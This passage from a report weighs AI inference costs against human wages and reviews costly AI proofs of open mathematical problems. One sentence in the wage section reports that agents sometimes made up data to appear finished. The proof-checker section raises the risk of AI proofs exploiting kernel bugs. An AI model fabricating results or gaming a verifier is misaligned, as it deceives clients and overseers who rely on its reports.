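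Zhu also shows that such estimates are sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Some tests may have leaked into training data, which would inflate the models' scores. Leaving out the suspect tests hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the estimated yearly price trend by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the main estimate of 0.73. Roodman's method could have a similar weakness, since the cheapest model to reach a score may have been trained for that kind of test.

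### Cheaper tasks and larger bills

Suppose a difficult job costs $1,000 with today's best agent. The next table projects the price of the same performance if prices fall at different rates. The second row assumes that the quarterly rate of decline slows steadily from 66% to 32% over two years.

| Assumed fall | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold per year | $77 | $6 |
| 66% per quarter, slowing to 32% | $27 | $3 |
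| 4.7-fold per year | $213 | $45 |
| Fourfold per year (Ord's estimate) | $250 | $63 |

Even the slowest of these rates would make the job 16 times cheaper in two years. But all the rates come from benchmarks or general estimates, and the price of a long agent job may not fall at the same rate as the price of answering an exam question.

Spending can still rise because customers also want the best performance available. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of running the best models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year, as models get larger and reason for longer. For example, a company might pay $10 each for 1,000 tasks. A year later, the same performance might cost 77 cents per task and the best available $30. If the company buys the best for half its tasks, its bill rises from $10,000 to about $15,400.

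McKinsey reports that businesses are spending much more on AI even as the cost per token falls. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023, though this total doesn't separate inference from training.

### List prices and actual bills

A model with a lower price per token can cost more to use. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran eight models on nine sets of tasks and compared every pair of models on each set. The model with the lower list price cost more in total in 55 of the 252 comparisons (21.8%). A revised version from May covers 12 sets of tasks, including work by agents, and reports a share of 32%.

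The main cause was the length of the chain of thought. On one AIME problem, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash found the same solution and wrote final answers of similar length:

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $14 | $3 |
| Reasoning tokens | 461 | 11,749 |
| Tokens in the answer | 562 | 586 |
| Cost of output | 1.4 cents | 3.7 cents |

When Chen and colleagues excluded the cost of reasoning tokens, the number of reversals per set of tasks fell from 6.1 to 1.8. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) finds that, when reasoning is on, it accounts for a median of 94.7% of spending on generated tokens.

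The largest reversal, 28-fold, was between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, but Claude Haiku 4.5 apparently ran without extended reasoning. On the same test, the reversal between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which both reasoned at length, was still more than sixfold.

The cost of answering a single question was also hard to predict. When the researchers sent the same question to the same model repeatedly, the number of reasoning tokens varied by up to 9.7-fold. A developer can therefore use an average to budget for thousands of questions, but not for a few expensive answers.

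*The Price of Thinking* (2026) shows that when a request omits the effort setting, the default differs between models, even those from the same company. Claude Sonnet 5 defaulted to high effort.

The reversal study compares costs without adjusting for accuracy, so the more expensive model may still be better value. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) accounts for accuracy by measuring the expected cost of a correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. By this measure, majority voting and self-revision rarely justified their cost. SELF-POT reports a similar case in mathematics, where using three answers and a judge made DeepSeek's Flash more expensive than a single, more accurate answer from Claude Opus 5.5.

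Ignoring a small model's failures understates what it costs to get a correct answer. In *OckBench* (2025), a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% right. The version with 397 billion parameters, which uses 17 billion for each token, averaged 26,200 tokens and got 67.5% right. Assuming two operations per active parameter for each token, the small model did more than twice as much computation per problem and about seven times as much per correct answer. Larger models did not clearly write less in the study by Laber and colleagues, so the larger model's saving here may come from differences in training as well as size.

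### Comparison with human wages

A person who hires an agent also has to check its work and redo the failures. Let a be the cost of one attempt by the agent, v the cost of checking it, p the chance that the result is acceptable and H the price of having a person do the job. A client who tries the agent first and hires a person after a failure pays a + v + (1 − p)H on average. This is cheaper than hiring the person immediately if

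a + v < pH.

eWeek's *AI Agents vs Human Workers* describes a study in which agents cost 90% to 96% less than people but succeeded less often. If checking were free, such an agent would pay for itself at a success rate of just 4% to 10%. If checking takes a fifth of the human price, it needs 24% to 30%. The agents sometimes made up data to appear finished, which makes quick checks risky. At the other extreme, GPT-5.2 Pro cost about four times as much as a person on the ARC-AGI puzzles, so even perfect answers would not have made it worthwhile.

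The Remote Labor Index can be used to calculate what whole projects cost with 2026 models. People had charged an average of $600 for each of its projects. The table uses the spending limit as the cost of an attempt. Fable 5's limit was $150, and the limit for Fable 5.2 is assumed to be the same.

| Model | Success rate | Expected saving, p × $600 | Spending limit | Left to pay for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
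| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 | Nothing |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 | Nothing |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 | Nothing |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $248 | $150 | $98 |

At $50 an hour, $98 pays for about two hours of checking per project. Agents may spend less than the limit, which would improve all four results. The calculation assumes that agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. Clients who know which types of project suit an agent can do much better than the average.

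In software, computation can already be a minor part of the cost. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76.8% of software tasks at an average of $3.80 per task under Sun and colleagues' policy of retrying at higher effort after a failed check. Suppose a programmer who charges $75 an hour would need two hours to do such a task and 20 minutes to review the agent's result. Trying the agent first would cost an average of about $64 per task, compared with $150 for the programmer alone. That total includes $3.80 for computation, $25 for review and about $35 for the programmer to redo the tasks the agent fails. A 13-fold fall in token prices would save about $3.50 per task, while halving the review time would save $12.50.

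On harder jobs, more computation may not make agents reliable enough. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* describes a test in which agents passed 26.2% of tasks overall and an average of 2.6% in the hardest group. One configuration used 763 million tokens, worth $630, and succeeded 2.9% of the time. At that rate, using the agent saves money only if the combined cost of an attempt and its checking is less than 3% of what a human would charge, and a careful review alone would often cost more than that.

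Long tasks make the problem worse if errors occur at a constant rate. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of finishing a four-hour task, each attempt costs 5% of a person's pay for the same task, and checking costs another 10%. The client retries until a result is acceptable.

| Length of task for a person | Chance of success | Attempts needed on average | Total cost as a share of human pay |
|---|---|---|---|
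| 4 hours | 50% | 2 | 30% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 4 | 60% |
| 12 hours | 12.5% | 8 | 120% |
| 16 hours | 6.3% | 16 | 240% |

The agent is cheaper than a person for tasks of up to about 11 hours. Making tokens 13 times cheaper would raise that limit only to 13 hours, because the client would still have to check every failure. If the agent could finish eight-hour tasks half the time, rather than four-hour tasks, the limit would rise to about 22 hours. The Remote Labor Index found no decline in success rate on longer projects, so assuming a constant error rate may be too pessimistic for some kinds of work. Where that assumption holds, a more reliable model or a cheaper way to check results is worth more to the client than another year of falling token prices.

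## Case reports: open mathematical problems solved with large budgets

Since September 2026, AI systems have solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In formal mathematics, a computer can check each attempt for almost nothing, so even a million failures cost little more than the compute used to produce them. When an agent works on a freelance project, the client has to pay someone to inspect every failure.

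### Proof checkers as verifiers

Lean is a programming language in which people or models write theorems and their proofs as code. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that every proof has to pass a small trusted program called the kernel, which accepts only valid steps. A system can therefore keep trying until it finds a correct proof, even if only one attempt in a million succeeds. With weaker verifiers, false acceptances limit how much extra attempts help. At the same success rate, a verifier that accepted one wrong proof in 10,000 would accept about 100 wrong proofs for every correct one.

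Checking also stops errors from compounding. Long proofs rely on lemmas, smaller results that later steps build on. If a proof needs ten lemmas and a system proves each of them 1% of the time, it gets all ten right in about one run in 10²⁰. If each lemma is checked separately and the system keeps those that pass, it needs about 1,000 attempts at individual lemmas on average. Somebody still has to find a list of lemmas that leads to the theorem, and checking helps little with that.

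A checker also can't tell whether the code states the theorem people had in mind. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard recommends asking about any AI-generated Lean proof:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

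The last question became more pressing in 2026, when AI models helped people find several bugs in proof checkers. Breitner had not seen an agent exploit one unless someone had asked it to. Still, developers wrote more independent checkers, and Breitner built one, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

Proofs in ordinary prose lack the protection of formalisation. In October, OpenAI withdrew three unformalised, AI-generated manuscripts in algebraic geometry after a sign error was found, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026).

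### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that such a breakdown can happen. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a solution in which a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and speeds up without limit, while its energy stays finite. The equations give the force needed to produce any chosen flow, so the hard part is finding a flow that breaks down while the force stays smooth.

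The official problem lets the solver choose the force, and finding a breakdown without any force is a separate question. Torres reports that in November the mathematician Terence Tao described an AI-assisted proof of the version without force as readable but incomplete.

OpenAI used an unreleased model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. In the group that found the proof, about 10,000 agents worked in parallel and could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The proof took about 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and 130 billion output tokens. The token total is 2,600 times the largest budget in AISI's hacking tests, but averages 13 million per agent. If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, their combined running time was about 100 years.

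OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). At Astra's launch price, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million. The agents used about 300 billion tokens on all the problems they tried, which Willison prices at $15 million in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The internal model's actual cost per token is not public. The $6.5 million would pay a mathematician $150,000 a year for 43 years. Mathematicians have together spent much longer than that on the problem, so the budget may be modest by human standards.

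OpenAI's staff guided the agents' work. They gave separate groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, along with some easier problems, including the same question about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's internal friction. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem for a fluid with no outside force in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups, and replaced the model with a further trained version during the run.

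GPT-6 Astra then formalised and checked the proof in Lean in another 17 hours. OpenAI doesn't describe Lean as part of the search, so the agents may have relied mainly on their own judgement until the end. Torres also summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The Lean proof establishes the theorem but can't confirm that the written argument is correct.

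### The matrix multiplication exponent

Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can get arbitrarily close to for very large matrices. Volker Strassen lowered the best known value to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 researchers had reached 2.371. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

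Maier describes how OpenAI's AI-generated papers settled the question in about two months. A result from late September lowered the exponent to below 2.258 for complex numbers, and one from 2 October lowered it to 9/4 (2.25). On 24 November, a 111-page paper proved that no method can do better. For n = 1,000, going from 2.371 to 2.25 reduces the number of operations from 13 million to 5.6 million, ignoring constant factors. Those factors matter a great deal in practice, and the result doesn't make computers faster.

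The November result is harder to explain as trial and error because it is a lower bound. A system can search for a faster algorithm by testing whether candidates multiply matrices correctly, but testing can't establish a lower bound, which covers every possible algorithm. The proof is by contradiction. If an algorithm beat the bound, one could use it to compress certain networks, which test whether all the words in a list are different, below a minimum size that OpenAI's companion papers establish.

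Outside OpenAI, Rafael Pass soon found an independent proof of the October bound, and Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam extended the bound to every field, meaning every number system with the usual four operations. Shpilka (2026) explained the method on 27 October in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of the exponent's exact value for methods that add, subtract and multiply. Strassen had shown in 1973 that allowing division as well doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields.

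The amount of compute used for these proofs doesn't appear to be public. The proofs are part of a larger collection, and most of its October results came from a single prompt each, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises. A single prompt can start a run of any length, so this doesn't imply a small budget.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann hypothesized that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2 (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The hypothesis implies the tightest possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

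On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The first, by far the hardest, gives an upper bound on certain sums over the primes. The second shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would contradict this bound. The third rules out zeros to the left of the line, because each would have a mirror image on the right.

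Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and several checkers accepted the proof. One checker took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

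Expert guidance mattered. Alpöge had prepared for the problem since he was a student, and he chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. But he says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that much of the later work lay in an area where he has little expertise. His timeline starts on 6 October with a technique from a result OpenAI had just released, and ends on 16 November.

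Alpöge has not disclosed how much compute he used, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out. The blog's pseudonymous author had spent $1,300 on a smaller mathematical result and guesses that the Riemann proof took at least 1,000 times as much computation. That would put the cost above $1 million, but little evidence supports the guess. Writing the final 17 million lines of code once would cost about $13,000 at Astra's launch price, assuming 15 tokens per line, or 255 million tokens in total. Most of the money probably went on finding the argument and on failed attempts to formalise it.

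### Failures and success rates

Companies say much less about the problems they fail to solve than about the ones they solve. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems by an early version of Astra. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the announcement, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI's Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success but hadn't spent much on each. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it had tried or what the failures cost.

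Without that number, a list of successes is weak evidence of reliability. A system that solves 2% of the problems it tries will produce about 20 proofs from a list of 1,000. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed in August that OpenAI's success rate was at most 1% to 5%. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the full cost was at least 20 to 100 times the cost of the successes. If the $2,000 covers all ten solutions, that minimum is $40,000 to $200,000, still far less than the cost of Navier–Stokes.

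A list of problems fixed in advance gives a proper success rate. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes individual breakthroughs as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research, and offers a benchmark of open problems to measure more than that. The problems were unsolved when Epoch AI chose them, but a program can check any proposed solution. According to Understanding AI, AI systems had solved 3 of the 50 by August 2026, mostly the less interesting ones.

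Models succeeded more often on problems that mathematicians had already solved but not published. In February, Harvey (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* that OpenAI had solved five of the ten problems in First Proof, a set that eleven mathematicians drew from their own research. Both scores predate the model that solved Navier–Stokes.

The September effort had mixed results too. About 170 billion of the 300 billion tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. The agents solved the Euler problem, but OpenAI's announcement gives no solution to any Millennium problem besides Navier–Stokes. The staff moved agents away from those other problems once Navier–Stokes looked more promising, so the attempts on them were not full-scale.

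The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence against the suspicion that AI only solves famous problems that happen to be easy for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who argues that people had for decades named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week before the proof, forecasters expected a solution around 2035. So people didn't single out the problem only after AI had solved it. But one problem can't show how often a similar effort would succeed on others.

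### Compute, models, guidance and choice of problem

Systems that call a model many times can clearly reach results that no person had reached. How much inference compute contributed to those results is much less clear, because other factors also changed from case to case.

| Result | Model | Known human contribution | Known compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten problems, August | Early version of GPT-6 Astra | Not disclosed | About $2,000 in tokens, excluding failures |
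| Navier–Stokes, September | Stronger internal model, updated during the run | Staff chose the versions, moved agents and shared ideas between groups | 130 billion output tokens |
| Matrix exponent, October and November | OpenAI system | Probably little prompting | Not public |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Claude | An expert chose the approach and guided the work | Not public |

An early Astra solved no Millennium problem on a small budget in August, and a stronger model solved one on a budget of millions in September. The better model or the larger budget might have been enough alone, or the system may have needed both. Giving the older model 130 billion tokens would help show which, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published such a test. It also hasn't compared the 10,000 agents with a smaller group using the same number of tokens. Teams did slightly worse than single agents in most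 of the equal-budget comparisons that *PACE* collected.

OpenAI came closer to isolating the effect of inference compute with the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An internal model disproved the leading conjecture about it in May 2026. OpenAI then measured how often its models solved the same problem with different amounts of inference compute. However, OpenAI chose this problem because a model had already solved it, so the results can't show how often extra compute would help on a problem chosen in advance.

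Information from other people also affects the choice of problem. OpenAI began its September effort after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. Even a false rumour can make a company willing to spend millions on a problem it would otherwise have given up on early. The rumour turned out to be about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved the Euler problem for a fluid with an outside force.

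The two experts' work is the closest thing to a repeat with cheaper models. According to Willison, they worked for almost a year and made extensive use of Claude and Codex, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. Their result, reached with publicly available models, is close to one that OpenAI's agents found in 50 hours, but the comparison is loose because the two theorems differ. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

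Future repeats will be harder to interpret because the proofs are now online. A cheaper model could look up the main idea or reproduce it from its training data, as Astra probably did when Epoch AI asked it to invent a training method.

### Long proofs and shorter ones

The prose version of the Riemann proof is about 60,000 pages long, several times the length of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs that people have written. This length could suggest that the system reasons very wastefully, but Alpöge made the proof long on purpose because he couldn't produce anything readable anyway. In his announcement, he wrote that it had exceeded 250,000 pages, which he later admitted was a joke, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

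On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original proof's length. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) tested the compact edition in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and it passed every check.

Human proofs also get shorter over time, though usually more slowly. In 1799, Paolo Ruffini took 500 pages to give a nearly complete proof that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel proved it in six pages in 1824.

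The original 17 million lines are therefore good evidence that the system wrote inefficiently, but we can infer little from them about how efficiently it searched. A search that stops at the first proof the checker accepts won't necessarily find a short one. Most of the compute may also go into attempts that don't appear in the finished proof. Shortening a proof takes compute as well, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how much it used. Because the team started from a complete argument, the short proof may have taken more compute in total than the long one.

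Outside mathematicians have made less progress in making the Riemann proof readable. Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, wrote a 265-page guide to the case of the zeta function with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler statements but proves none of them outright, so it still depends on the Lean code for the hardest part. Mathematicians have made more progress with some of the other results. Pass and Shpilka gave explicit versions of the faster matrix method, and human mathematicians substantially improved the unit distance result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine.

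For mathematicians, much of the work remains when only a computer can follow a proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard on the Riemann hypothesis: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, expects that extracting the ideas from the code will take years.
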